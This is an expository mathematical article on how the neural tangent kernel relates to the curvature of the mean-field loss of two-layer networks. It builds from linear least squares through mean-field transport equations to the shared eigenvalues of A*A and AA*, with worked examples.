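# The neural tangent kernel as the curvature of the mean-field loss near a solution, and what its eigenvalues say about convergence

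## Background: curvature and learning speed in linear least squares

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs to a neural network. It measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced it in 2018 to describe how very wide networks learn. Around the same time, other researchers described a wide network with a single hidden layer using only the distribution of its neurons' parameters. They wrote the training error as a function of that distribution, called the mean-field loss. Where the network fits its data exactly, the curvature of the mean-field loss has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the NTK, and those eigenvalues determine how fast each part of a small remaining error disappears.

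A simpler form of this relation holds in linear least squares, the ordinary method of fitting a line or curve to points. The proof takes two lines and needs no approximation.

### A linear model and its residual

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns an input x into an output. In a linear model the output is a weighted sum,

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₚφₚ(x).

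The weights w₁, …, wₚ are the parameters, the numbers φ₁(x), …, φₚ(x) are the features of the input x, and the function φ that maps x to its features is the feature map. The model is called linear because it is linear in the parameters, which only multiply the features. It need not be linear in x. With the features 1, x and x², for example, its graph can be a parabola.

Suppose there are n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with targets y₁, …, yₙ, the values that the model ought to produce. Write the features of each input as one row of a matrix J with n rows and p columns. J is the Jacobian: its entry in row i and column k is the derivative of the output on xᵢ with respect to wₖ. The n outputs together are Jw, and what remains to learn is the residual,

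u = y − Jw,

a list of n errors. The squared loss is half their mean square:

L = (u₁² + … + uₙ²) / 2n.

Gradient descent lowers this loss by repeatedly moving each parameter a little way against the slope of L. One step adds ηJᵀu/n to w, where η is the step size and Jᵀ, the transpose, is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Now let the steps shrink towards zero, and let the time t be the number of steps multiplied by η. The jumps merge into a smooth motion, gradient flow:

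dw/dt = Jᵀu/n.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) point out in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that gradient descent is the most basic numerical method for solving this differential equation. Over a fixed training time, their bound on the gap between gradient descent and the exact solution shrinks in proportion to the step size.

### The Hessian and the kernel matrix

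For a loss with one parameter, the second derivative gives the curvature of its graph. With p parameters there is a second derivative for every pair of them, and together they fill a p-by-p matrix, the Hessian. Differentiating L twice gives

Hessian = JᵀJ/n.

The Hessian JᵀJ/n does not depend on w or y, so the loss has the same curvature at every point, though it may curve more in some directions than in others. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a direction v that M only stretches, Mv = λv, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. The spectrum is the list of all the eigenvalues. Because the Hessian is symmetric, it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the second derivative of the loss along its eigenvector.

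The residual follows an equation of its own. The targets stay fixed, so u changes only because w does:

du/dt = −J dw/dt = −(JJᵀ/n)u = −Hu.

H stands for JJᵀ/n, not the Hessian. It has one row and one column per data point, while the Hessian has one of each per parameter. The entry of JJᵀ for the inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is the inner product φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ), which is the sum of the products of their corresponding features. A function of two inputs that has this form is called a kernel, so H is a kernel matrix.

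The Hessian and the kernel matrix usually differ in size, but they have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If JᵀJv = μv with μ and v non-zero, then JJᵀ(Jv) = J(JᵀJv) = μ(Jv). Jv is non-zero because Jᵀ(Jv) = μv is non-zero, so Jv is an eigenvector of JJᵀ with eigenvalue μ. Exchanging J and Jᵀ proves the converse, and dividing both matrices by n scales their eigenvalues equally. Each non-zero eigenvalue also has the same multiplicity in both matrices, because J maps linearly independent eigenvectors with that eigenvalue to linearly independent eigenvectors.

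The vector Jv is the change in the n outputs when the parameters move along v, so the proof pairs each curved direction in parameter space with a pattern of errors on the data. The pairing also reduces computation. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, but if the data set has a thousand points, all the non-zero eigenvalues can be computed from a thousand-by-thousand matrix. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses this to compute the sum of squared eigenvalues of a large parameter-side matrix from its small "dual" on the data side.

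### Each mode decays at its own rate

Let v₁, …, vₙ be the eigenvectors of H, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. Any starting residual is a sum of them, u(0) = √n(c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ), and the component along one eigenvector is a mode. Because H only stretches vᵢ, the equation du/dt = −Hu splits into n separate equations. Each has the form da/dt = −λᵢa, whose solution is exponential decay. Mode i therefore shrinks by the factor exp(−λᵢt), and the loss is

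L(t) = ½ Σ cᵢ² exp(−2λᵢt).

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and Xiao (2021), in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, both do this calculation before turning to neural networks. They leave the factor 1/n out of the loss, which makes every eigenvalue n times larger and every training time n times shorter. The speed depends on whether the feature vectors of the data can together correct every pattern of error, and on how strongly they do so. Zhao stresses that the number of parameters does not directly affect the speed.

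The loss is a sum of exponentials that decay at different rates. The modes with large eigenvalues decay first, so the loss falls steeply at the start, and later the smallest non-zero eigenvalue determines how fast it falls. Stopping early therefore leaves the modes with small eigenvalues largely unfitted. Ali and colleagues compare early stopping with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Starting from w = 0, gradient flow has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of each mode by time t, while ridge regression with penalty 1/t fits λ/(λ + 1/t). These fractions are similar enough that Ali and colleagues could prove that the expected squared error of the weights under gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that under ridge regression, at any t.

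### Two similar inputs

Take two inputs whose feature vectors have length 1 and inner product 0.9, for instance (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.436). Here n = 2, and du/dt = −Hu becomes

du₁/dt = −0.50u₁ − 0.45u₂
du₂/dt = −0.45u₁ − 0.50u₂.

Adding the two lines shows that u₁ + u₂ decays at rate 0.95, and subtracting them shows that u₁ − u₂ decays at rate 0.05. Errors of the same sign on the two inputs belong to the fast mode, and errors of opposite sign belong to the slow one. A mode with decay rate λ falls to 1% of its initial size when λt = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so the fast mode takes about 4.8 time units and the slow one about 92.

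This happens because the features of the two inputs overlap. When a weight change raises the output on one input to correct its error, it also raises the output on the other by 0.9 times as much. The corrections therefore reinforce each other when both outputs are too low, and nearly cancel when one is too low and the other too high. To remove the errors (1, 1), the weights must move about 1.03 units. To remove (1, −1), they must move about 4.5 units, along a direction in which the curvature of the loss is one nineteenth as large.

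The loss can fall almost to zero while most of the error in the slow mode remains. With a starting residual of (1, 0.8), almost all of the error is in the fast mode, and by t = 4.85 the loss has dropped by more than 99%, from 0.41 to about 0.003. The difference between the two errors, which measures the slow mode, has shrunk only from 0.20 to 0.16. With a starting residual of (1, −1), all of the error is in the slow mode, and the loss falls only from 0.5 to about 0.31 over the same period.

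### Step size and condition number

Unlike gradient flow, gradient descent has a step size η, and each step multiplies mode i by 1 − ηλᵢ. The mode shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means η < 2/λᵢ. As Grosse explains in *A Toy Model*, the error falls steadily when ηλᵢ is below 1, and changes sign at every step while it shrinks when ηλᵢ is between 1 and 2. At exactly 2 it oscillates without shrinking, and beyond 2 it grows without limit. All modes share one step size, so the steepest direction limits it to less than 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. In the two-input example this limit is about 2.1.

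How quickly gradient descent can converge depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest non-zero one. *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the best fixed step, 2/(λmin + λmax), at which the slowest modes are multiplied by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step. For the two similar inputs, κ is 19 and the best step is 2. Both modes then lose a tenth of their size at each step and fall below 1% of their initial size after 44 steps. With κ = 1,000, the same reduction takes about 2,300 steps.

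### What a zero eigenvalue means

The proof of the shared spectrum covers only non-zero eigenvalues, and zero has a different meaning for each matrix.

A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian corresponds to a flat direction, along which the parameters can move without changing any output on the data. For example, a straight line fitted to a single point can pivot around that point and still fit it. Gradient descent never moves along a flat direction, so, as Grosse shows, it ends at the minimiser closest to its starting point. If it starts at w = 0, this is the minimiser with the smallest norm.

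A zero eigenvalue of the kernel matrix corresponds to an error that training never removes. RBC Borealis' *Gradient flow* uses the example of fitting a line to three points, which in general do not lie on one line. If the points are at x = −1, 0 and 1, the line's outputs satisfy f₁ − 2f₂ + f₃ = 0 for any slope and intercept, so no change of parameters can reduce an error in the proportions 1, −2, 1. The eigenvalues of H are 1, 2/3 and 0. For the targets 1, 0, 1, the residual ends at (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) and the loss stays at 1/9. In the general solution that *Neural Spectrum Alignment* (2019) gives for gradient descent with a fixed kernel matrix, this part of the error stays constant while the other parts decay. It also does not depend on the initial weights, and *Optimization* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes, concludes that it would be present even at the global minimum.

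A model with more parameters than data points always has flat directions, but training may still be able to remove all of its error. If the kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalue, gradient flow drives the loss to zero for any targets, and the parameters approach a zero-error solution.

### Learning speed before the tangent kernel

Researchers were calculating learning speed from eigenvalues long before 2018. In *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991) calculated the spectrum of the Hessian for a simple network model and derived the model's learning time. The model in their conference paper, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, is a single linear neuron, whose Hessian is the covariance matrix of the inputs (the average product of each pair of input components).

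Le Cun and colleagues found that, for independent random inputs with mean zero, learning is slowest when there are as many examples as inputs, because the smallest non-zero eigenvalue then approaches zero. Their simulations of a neuron with 100 inputs showed the predicted peak in learning time. If the inputs have a non-zero mean m, one eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With many examples, it is close to Nm² + v for N inputs of variance v, while all the others are close to v. For 100 inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal chance, the largest eigenvalue is about 25.25 and the others are about 0.25, which gives a condition number of about 101. Subtracting the mean from every input reduces it to about 1. They used this result to explain why networks train faster with activation functions that are symmetric around zero, which practitioners had known only from experience.

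*Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) still uses the linear model. It starts from the same equation, with a matrix of weights instead of a single list, and the eigenvalues again determine how fast the model learns each direction.

### When the features move

In a neural network, the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters replace the fixed features of the linear model, and the Jacobian depends on w. For example, a single neuron with output a·tanh(bx), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function, has derivative ax(1 − tanh²(bx)) with respect to b. This derivative contains both a and b, which change during training.

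The residual equation du/dt = −(J(w)J(w)ᵀ/n)u still holds exactly at every moment, and the kernel in it is the tangent kernel. But the kernel's eigenvectors and eigenvalues may change as the weights move, and Xiao notes that the equation then has no general solution. The Hessian changes too, since the second derivatives of the output are no longer zero. Near a minimum the linear picture returns in part, because the second-order approximation of the loss there has constant curvature, as *Taylor approximations* (2021) explains. How far the features move determines whether the kernel's eigenvalues still describe that curvature, and how much they reveal about earlier training.

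## 2018: the loss written as a function of the distribution of neurons

The features of a two-layer network move during training, but its output remains linear in the distribution of its neurons. Four groups built a theory on this fact in April and May 2018. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, showed that an equation for the distribution describes training by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a single example. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved a similar limit without assuming that the network's gradients are bounded. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, and Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, concentrated on where training ends.

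### From a list of neurons to a distribution

A two-layer network passes its input to N neurons and averages their outputs. Each neuron has its own list of parameters θ, usually some input weights w, an offset b and an output weight a. It contributes σ(x;θ) = a·s(w·x + b), where s is the activation function, for example tanh or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of the network is

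f(x) = (σ(x;θ₁) + … + σ(x;θ_N)) / N.

Exchanging two neurons leaves this average unchanged. All that matters is how many neurons have each setting of the parameters. So think of θ as the position of a point in a space with D dimensions, one for each parameter of a neuron, and let ρ be the distribution that puts mass 1/N on each of the N points. The output becomes

f(x;ρ) = ∫ σ(x;θ) ρ(dθ),

which is the average of σ(x;θ) over neurons drawn from ρ. The formula also makes sense when ρ is a continuous cloud, the limit of an infinitely wide network. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, point out that many different networks therefore have a small error, because any sample of neurons that approximates a good ρ will do.

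The factor 1/N keeps the size of the output stable as the network grows, but it also makes the derivative of the loss with respect to each neuron N times smaller. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying the step size by N compensates for this, so each neuron moves at a speed that does not depend on the width.

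### The loss as a sum over pairs of neurons

Write y(x) for the target and E for the average over the data. The mean-field loss is half the mean squared error, L(ρ) = ½E[(y(x) − f(x;ρ))²], and expanding the square gives

L(ρ) = C + ∫ V(θ) ρ(dθ) + ½ ∬ U(θ,θ′) ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ′),

with

C = ½E[y(x)²],
V(θ) = −E[y(x) σ(x;θ)],
U(θ,θ′) = E[σ(x;θ) σ(x;θ′)].

The constant C is the loss of a network that always outputs zero. V(θ) is negative when a neuron's output tends to agree with the target, so such neurons lower the loss. The neuron kernel U is positive for two neurons with similar outputs, so duplicates add to the loss, and negative for two neurons whose outputs tend to have opposite signs. Mei and colleagues use the full squared error, which doubles every term, while Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden use half the squared error and write F for −V and K for U. Both groups use terms from physics and describe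 V as an external potential acting on each particle and U as an interaction between pairs.

The neuron kernel U corresponds to the Hessian JᵀJ/n in linear least squares. Each entry of that Hessian is the average, over the data, of the product of two features. U has an entry for each pair of possible neurons, computed in the same way. The mean-field loss is thus a least-squares problem with infinitely many fixed features, one for every θ, and with ρ as the weights. These weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, but a neuron can still lower the output because its output weight a can have either sign.

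### Completing the square

Suppose that some distribution ρ* fits the target exactly, so that y(x) = ∫ σ(x;θ) ρ*(dθ). The residual is then

u(x) = y(x) − f(x;ρ) = −∫ σ(x;θ) (ρ − ρ*)(dθ).

Squaring it and averaging over the data gives

L(ρ) = ½ ∬ U(θ,θ′) (ρ − ρ*)(dθ) (ρ − ρ*)(dθ′).

The formula above is an identity, so it holds for every ρ, however far it is from ρ*. A Taylor expansion of the loss in the parameters, by contrast, is accurate only near the point of expansion. Statisticians use the same expression, which they call a kernel or maximum mean discrepancy, to measure how far apart two distributions are. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) start from it in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*.

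If no distribution fits the target, a linear term remains. Mei and colleagues derive the general expansion around any distribution ρ*, which for the half squared error is

L(ρ) − L(ρ*) = ∫ Ψ(θ;ρ*) (ρ − ρ*)(dθ) + ½ ∬ U(θ,θ′) (ρ − ρ*)(dθ) (ρ − ρ*)(dθ′),

where Ψ(θ;ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ,θ′) ρ(dθ′) = −E[u(x) σ(x;θ)]. The function Ψ gives the change in the loss per unit of mass added at θ. At a zero-error solution the residual u is zero, so Ψ is zero for every θ and only the quadratic term is left. At a minimiser with some remaining error, the linear term is zero or positive, and the quadratic form is a lower bound on the excess loss. Noise in the labels does not change this picture much: y(x) becomes the average label for the input x, and the noise adds a constant to the loss.

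A tiny network makes these formulas concrete. Let the inputs be 1 and −1, equally often, and let the target be y(x) = x. Each neuron has two parameters, θ = (a, b), and the output abx. It has no activation function, so it is linear in x, though not in its parameters. If m is the average of ab over all neurons, the network's output is mx. Here C = ½, V(θ) = −ab and U(θ,θ′) = aba′b′, and the loss is

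L = ½ − m + ½m² = ½(1 − m)².

Every distribution with m = 1 is a zero-error solution. The neurons can all be at (1, 1), all at (−1, −1), half at each of those points, or all at (2, ½). The quadratic form vanishes on the difference between any two solutions because they give the same function. A loss of zero therefore determines the function on the data but not the neurons, and ρ* can be any of the solutions without changing L(ρ).

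### Mixing neurons and moving them

The quadratic form is never negative, because it is half the average of a square, so the loss is convex when distributions are mixed. For two distributions ρ₀ and ρ₁, the second derivative of the loss with respect to s along the mixture (1 − s)ρ₀ + sρ₁, where s runs from 0 to 1, is E[(f(x;ρ₁) − f(x;ρ₀))²]. This is the mean squared difference between the two outputs, so the loss cannot rise and then fall along the path. Mei and colleagues note that researchers had already described learning as a convex problem in an infinite-dimensional space in papers from 1996 and 2006.

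Gradient descent, however, does not mix distributions. It changes each neuron's parameters gradually, while mixing removes a fraction of the neurons from one place and creates the same number elsewhere, possibly far away. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to a gas whose particles cannot jump. If the neurons occupy two separate regions throughout some period of training, the share in each region stays constant during it, even if a different split would lower the loss.

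The loss is generally not convex along paths that move the neurons. In the tiny network, let ρ₀ have all its neurons at (1, 1) and ρ₁ all its neurons at (−1, −1). Any mixture of the two has m = 1 and a loss of zero. But if every neuron moves in a straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), the loss rises from 0 to ½ at the halfway point (0, 0), where m = 0, and then falls back to 0.

To state this in general, mathematicians use the Wasserstein distance W₂. Consider all the ways of moving mass to turn one distribution into the other, and average the squared distance travelled over the mass. W₂ is the square root of the smallest such average. The shortest paths for this distance, its geodesics, move mass in straight lines, as in the example. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, and Chizat and colleagues both identify the lack of convexity along geodesics as the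 main obstacle to proving convergence, since the standard proofs rely on this convexity.

Spreading fixed neurons over the whole parameter space and training only their output weights keeps the problem convex, but the number of neurons required grows exponentially with the dimension. Chizat and Bach compared this method with gradient descent on all the parameters. In several synthetic problems, gradient descent needed only a few more neurons than the simplest solution contains. In one illustration, a ReLU network trained to learn a target produced by four neurons failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100.

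### The transport equation

Under gradient flow, with the step multiplied by N, each neuron moves downhill on the function Ψ:

dθ/dt = −∇Ψ(θ;ρ).

The gradient ∇ is with respect to θ. When all the neurons follow this rule, their distribution obeys the transport equation

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ;ρ)).

The left side is the rate at which the density of neurons changes at a fixed position θ. On the right, −∇Ψ is the velocity of a neuron at θ, and multiplying it by ρ gives the flow of neurons through that position. The divergence ∇· measures how much more flows out of a small region than into it. Density therefore rises where more neurons arrive than leave, and the total mass never changes. The equation is nonlinear because Ψ depends on ρ. As neurons move, the residual changes, which changes the direction in which every other neuron moves.

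The loss never increases along the flow. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden calculate its rate of change as dL/dt = −∫ |∇Ψ|² ρ(dθ), which is minus the average squared speed of the neurons. They also derive an equation for the residual from the same transport equation, and the kernel in the residual equation is the tangent kernel.

The transport equation is a Wasserstein gradient flow, meaning steepest descent on the loss when W₂ measures how far the distribution has moved. In a short time τ, the distribution ρ moves approximately to the distribution ρ′ that minimises

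L(ρ′) + W₂(ρ′,ρ)²/(2τ).

The first term rewards a lower loss and the second penalises the distance the neurons travel. A different measure of distance would give a different path, even with the same loss.

In the tiny network, Ψ(θ;ρ) = −(1 − m)ab, so a neuron at (a, b) has velocity (1 − m)(b, a). Suppose the neurons start evenly spread around the circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), so that m = 0. While m is below 1, the flow stretches the circle along the diagonal a = b and squeezes it along the diagonal a = −b, which raises m. The motion stops when m reaches 1, and by then the circle has become an ellipse with half-axes of about 2.06 and 0.49. This ellipse is another zero-error solution, and training reaches it rather than one of the others because of the starting distribution. Peyré treats linear networks with any number of inputs and outputs, and shows that if the neurons start with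 a Gaussian distribution, their distribution stays Gaussian throughout training.

"Mean field" refers to the integral in Ψ, because each neuron interacts with the others only through this average over all of them. *Mean field sequence*, a 2026 series by Dmitry and Lauren on the forum LessWrong about interpretability (the study of what networks compute internally), uses the name loosely for a family of methods from many-body physics. These methods mostly concern Bayesian learning, which studies the probability distribution of a network's weights given the data, rather than the path that gradient descent takes. Their central condition is self-consistency, which means that each neuron responds statistically to a background that all the neurons produce together. The mean-field loss and its transport equation do not depend on that theory.

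### How closely a finite network follows the equation

A finite network does not have a smooth density, but the transport equation still applies if we read it as a statement about averages over the neurons. Chizat and Bach show that a network of any width trained by exact gradient flow satisfies the equation exactly. The width affects only the starting distribution, which is a set of N points for a network with N neurons. If these points approach a continuous distribution as N grows, the whole path of training up to any fixed time approaches the path that starts from that distribution.

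Stochastic gradient descent adds random errors and finite steps. Mei and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small steps, the gap between the network and the equation is at most roughly proportional to √(D/N), where D is the number of parameters per neuron. This bound also grows exponentially with training time, so it is useful only if the flow reaches a good solution quickly. Their 2019 paper removed the dependence on D and extended the result to unbounded output weights.

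Sirignano and Spiliopoulos checked the limit on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained networks of increasing width and plotted histograms of the weights between the hidden layer and the output. The histograms were nearly identical for 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons. They also proved that any fixed number of neurons become statistically independent as the width grows, a property called propagation of chaos. Their theorems cover a fixed period of training and do not establish where training ends up.

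A wide network can also come close to the loss of any solution of the mean-field problem. Mei and colleagues show that the expected loss of N neurons drawn independently from ρ* exceeds L(ρ*) by an amount proportional to 1/N. For the ellipse in the tiny network, the excess is about 0.31/N, or 0.003 for 100 neurons. This proves that networks with such a low loss exist, but not that training finds them.

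### Where training ends

The distribution stops changing when ∇Ψ is zero at every neuron. A minimiser must satisfy a stronger condition, that every neuron is at a global minimum of Ψ. If the tiny network starts with every neuron at (0, 0), then Ψ = −ab, which has zero gradient there, so no neuron moves and the loss stays at ½. But Ψ is −1 at (1, 1), so moving even a little mass there would lower the loss.

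Such failures also occur in less artificial settings. Mei and colleagues trained a network of 800 neurons to separate two Gaussian distributions with the same mean but different variances, using an activation function that first falls and then rises. Training led to a low error with one scale of random initial weights and a high error with another, and the transport equation predicted both outcomes.

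For stochastic gradient descent without added noise, Mei and colleagues proved convergence to a near-optimal loss only in particular examples of this kind, with suitable activation functions. Their general theorem covers a version that adds random noise to every step and penalises large parameters. The noise spreads the neurons over the whole parameter space, and under smoothness assumptions their distribution converges to the single stationary distribution of the modified equation. If the noise is small enough, the final loss is arbitrarily close to the lowest penalised loss. The training time does not depend on N, but judging by the proof, it can grow exponentially with D.

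Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden use the output weight instead of noise. They write a neuron's output as cφ(x;z), where c is the output weight and z is the other parameters, so that Ψ = cG(z) for some function G. They assume that z ranges over a bounded space without edges, that the initial distribution has neurons at every z, that the network can represent the target, and that the distribution of neurons converges. Suppose the limit is not a minimiser. Then G is non-zero in some region where the limit has no neurons. If G has a positive maximum there, at z₁, the output weights of nearby neurons decrease until they are negative, and then these neurons move towards z₁. They end up in the region where the limit has no neurons, which is a contradiction. The case where G is negative is similar. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden present this as a formal argument, not a complete proof.

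The theorem of Chizat and Bach is rigorous and covers other convex losses besides the squared error. Its main structural assumption is homogeneity. Doubling all the parameters of a ReLU neuron without an offset, for example, multiplies its output by four. For bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid, the output only needs to be proportional to the output weight. The other main assumption, in the ReLU-like case, is that the initial neurons form a barrier between a small sphere around the origin and a larger one, so that every continuous path between the spheres meets the barrier. A uniform distribution on a sphere between the two satisfies this, as does the circle in the tiny network, but no finite set of neurons can. The theorem also has technical smoothness conditions that the usual ReLU parameters violate, so Chizat and Bach proved their ReLU result for a modified parameterisation.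 Peyré reports that later work handled ReLU properly.

Under these assumptions, if the distribution of neurons converges, its limit is a global minimiser of the loss. The theorem does not prove that the distribution converges. Chizat and Bach regarded failure to converge as unlikely but could not rule it out, and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden could not exclude that some neurons move off to infinity. The theorem also does not give a convergence rate or a sufficient number of neurons, and Peyré lists the number of neurons as the main open problem. Chizat and colleagues add that the guarantee does not extend to flows in which mass can only move. In a homogeneous network, a neuron can also grow or shrink, which has the same effect on the output as adding or removing neurons. This restores some of the freedom that mixing allows.

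In 2018, Mei and colleagues gave a convergence rate without noise, but only near a stationary point where all the neurons share a single position θ*. If Ψ curves upwards at θ* in every direction, neurons that start close enough converge to θ* exponentially fast. This condition always fails at a zero-error solution, because Ψ is zero there for every θ and so has no curvature. In the tiny network, Ψ is zero everywhere when all the neurons are at (1, 1). If they all move to (1.1, 1.1), m rises to 1.21 and Ψ becomes 0.21ab, which drives them back. They return because their own displacement changes Ψ, and the neuron kernel determines that change.

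## 2018 to 2019: the tangent kernel and the curvature at a zero-error solution

Suppose every neuron of the tiny network sits at (1, 1), and a small push moves them all away. The output is now slightly wrong, and how fast training corrects it depends on how much the output changes when neurons move. The tangent kernel and the curvature of the mean-field loss at a zero-error solution both measure this change, because both come from the same linear operator.

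### The tangent kernel of a two-layer network

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the kernel for networks with any number of layers. Its value for two inputs x and x′ is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at x and at x′ with respect to all the parameters.

When the output is an average over N neurons, its gradient with respect to the parameters of neuron j is ∇σ(x;θⱼ)/N. The inner product is therefore a sum of N terms, each divided by N². Multiplying the step by N turns this sum into an average over the neurons:

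H(x,x′) = ∫ ∇σ(x;θ)·∇σ(x′;θ) ρ(dθ).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler divide the output by √N instead of N and leave the step alone, which leads to the same kernel. For neurons of the form a·s(w·x), without an offset, H(x,x′) is the average over the neurons of

s(w·x) s(w·x′) + a² s′(w·x) s′(w·x′) (x·x′),

where s′ is the derivative of the activation function. The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the input weights. The kernel is slightly older than its name: *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bach had studied essentially the same function in 2017.

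As an operator, H turns a function g of the input into (Hg)(x) = E[H(x,x′) g(x′)], where the average is over x′. With n data points, H multiplies the vector of n values of g by the kernel matrix divided by n, as with JJᵀ/n in linear least squares.

### The residual equation

Each neuron moves with velocity −∇Ψ. Since Ψ(θ;ρ) = −E[u(x′) σ(x′;θ)], this velocity is

dθ/dt = E[u(x′) ∇σ(x′;θ)].

The output on x changes at the rate ∇σ(x;θ)·dθ/dt, averaged over the neurons. Inserting the velocity gives E[H(x,x′) u(x′)], and because the target does not change,

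du/dt = −Hu.

Mei and colleagues credit Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden with first stating this equation explicitly for the mean-field limit. The equation also holds exactly at any finite width if H is the kernel of the current neurons, because finite networks obey the transport equation too. The same calculation gives the change in the output on an input outside the data, since H(x,x′) is defined for any x.

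H changes as the neurons move, but the loss still obeys a simple rule. Write ⟨g,h⟩ for E[g(x)h(x)] and ‖g‖² for ⟨g,g⟩. Then L = ½‖u‖² and

dL/dt = −⟨u,Hu⟩.

If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some λ > 0 throughout training, the right side is at most −2λL, and the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−2λt). *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) uses this argument for networks of finite width. It also describes an early result by Du and colleagues, who proved that gradient descent on sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks converges exponentially to zero training error, at a rate controlled by the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix.

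Training can stop at a non-zero error u only if Hu = 0. In the tiny network, ∇σ(x;θ) = (bx, ax), so H(x,x′) = Sxx′, where S is the average of a² + b² over the neurons. The residual (1 − m)x decays at rate S, which is zero in the stuck network with every neuron at (0, 0). An error that is the same on both inputs has eigenvalue zero, because abx cannot be a non-zero constant for any a and b.

After a push from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), the tiny network's error therefore decays at rate 2.42 at first, then at a rate close to 2 as the neurons return toward (1, 1).

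### Moving every neuron a little

To find the curvature of the mean-field loss, let v be a rule that assigns a displacement v(θ) to each position θ, and move every neuron from θ to θ + εv(θ), where ε is small. Expand σ in powers of ε and average over the neurons. The output changes by εAv + ½ε²q, up to terms of order ε³, with

(Av)(x) = ∫ ∇σ(x;θ)·v(θ) ρ(dθ),
q(x) = ∫ v(θ)ᵀ ∇²σ(x;θ) v(θ) ρ(dθ).

The operator A turns a movement of the neurons into a first-order change in the output. It plays the same role as the Jacobian J in the linear model. The function q contains the second derivatives ∇²σ, which do not appear in the linear model.

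The new residual is u − εAv − ½ε²q. Squaring it, averaging and halving gives the loss

½‖u‖² − ε⟨u,Av⟩ + ½ε²(‖Av‖² − ⟨u,q⟩) + terms of order ε³.

The bracket is the second derivative of the loss along the movement. The Gauss-Newton part, ‖Av‖², contains only first derivatives of the output and is never negative. The residual part, −⟨u,q⟩, can be positive or negative. It equals the average of vᵀ∇²Ψv over the neurons, which is the curvature that would remain if each neuron moved alone through a fixed Ψ.

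At a zero-error solution u = 0, so the slope and the residual part both vanish:

L = ½ε²‖Av‖² + terms of order ε³.

The loss can therefore curve upwards even though Ψ is flat, a case outside the 2018 stability condition of Mei and colleagues.

Arbel, Salim and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Gradient Flow*, calculated the same second derivative for particles that move towards a target distribution. Their loss is the quadratic form from completing the square, and they show that it covers training one network to imitate another of the same type. Under smoothness assumptions, they prove that the residual part can lower the second derivative by at most a constant times √L times the average squared movement. Reducing the loss by a factor of 100 therefore reduces this bound by a factor of 10.

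Far from a solution, the flow may not bring the loss down that far. Arbel and colleagues ran it with 1,000 particles that started around 10, and the target was a standard Gaussian distribution centred at 0. Most particles collapsed to a single point near the centre of the target, some drifted away from it, and the error never fell below 10⁻³. When they added random noise to the positions at which they evaluated the gradient, the error fell below 10⁻⁴.

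The residual part can also be nonzero at the minimum if no distribution of neurons fits the target, or if the loss includes a penalty, as in *Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent* (Chizat, 2020). Curvature under movement is also the natural object to study in other non-convex problems. *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context* (2024) proposes a kernel on neuron movements as the fundamental quantity for the second-order behaviour of Wasserstein gradient flows.

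### Why the eigenvalues agree

Measure the size of a movement by its average square over the neurons, and write ⟨v,w⟩ for the average of v(θ)·w(θ). The transpose of J becomes the adjoint of A, the operator A* for which ⟨Av,g⟩ = ⟨v,A*g⟩. Writing out both sides shows that

(A*g)(θ) = E[g(x) ∇σ(x;θ)].

With u in place of g, this is the velocity of a neuron during training. Gradient flow moves the neurons by A*u, and the output then changes by AA*u. The residual equation therefore implies that AA* = H, which is easy to confirm directly:

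(AA*g)(x) = ∫ ∇σ(x;θ)·E[g(x′) ∇σ(x′;θ)] ρ(dθ) = E[H(x,x′) g(x′)].

The curvature involves A*A, since ‖Av‖² = ⟨v,A*Av⟩, while H = AA*. The proof for JᵀJ and JJᵀ also works with A in place of J, so A*A and H have the same non-zero eigenvalues. For these eigenvalues, A maps each eigenvector v of A*A to an eigenfunction Av of H, and A* maps eigenfunctions of H to eigenvectors of A*A.

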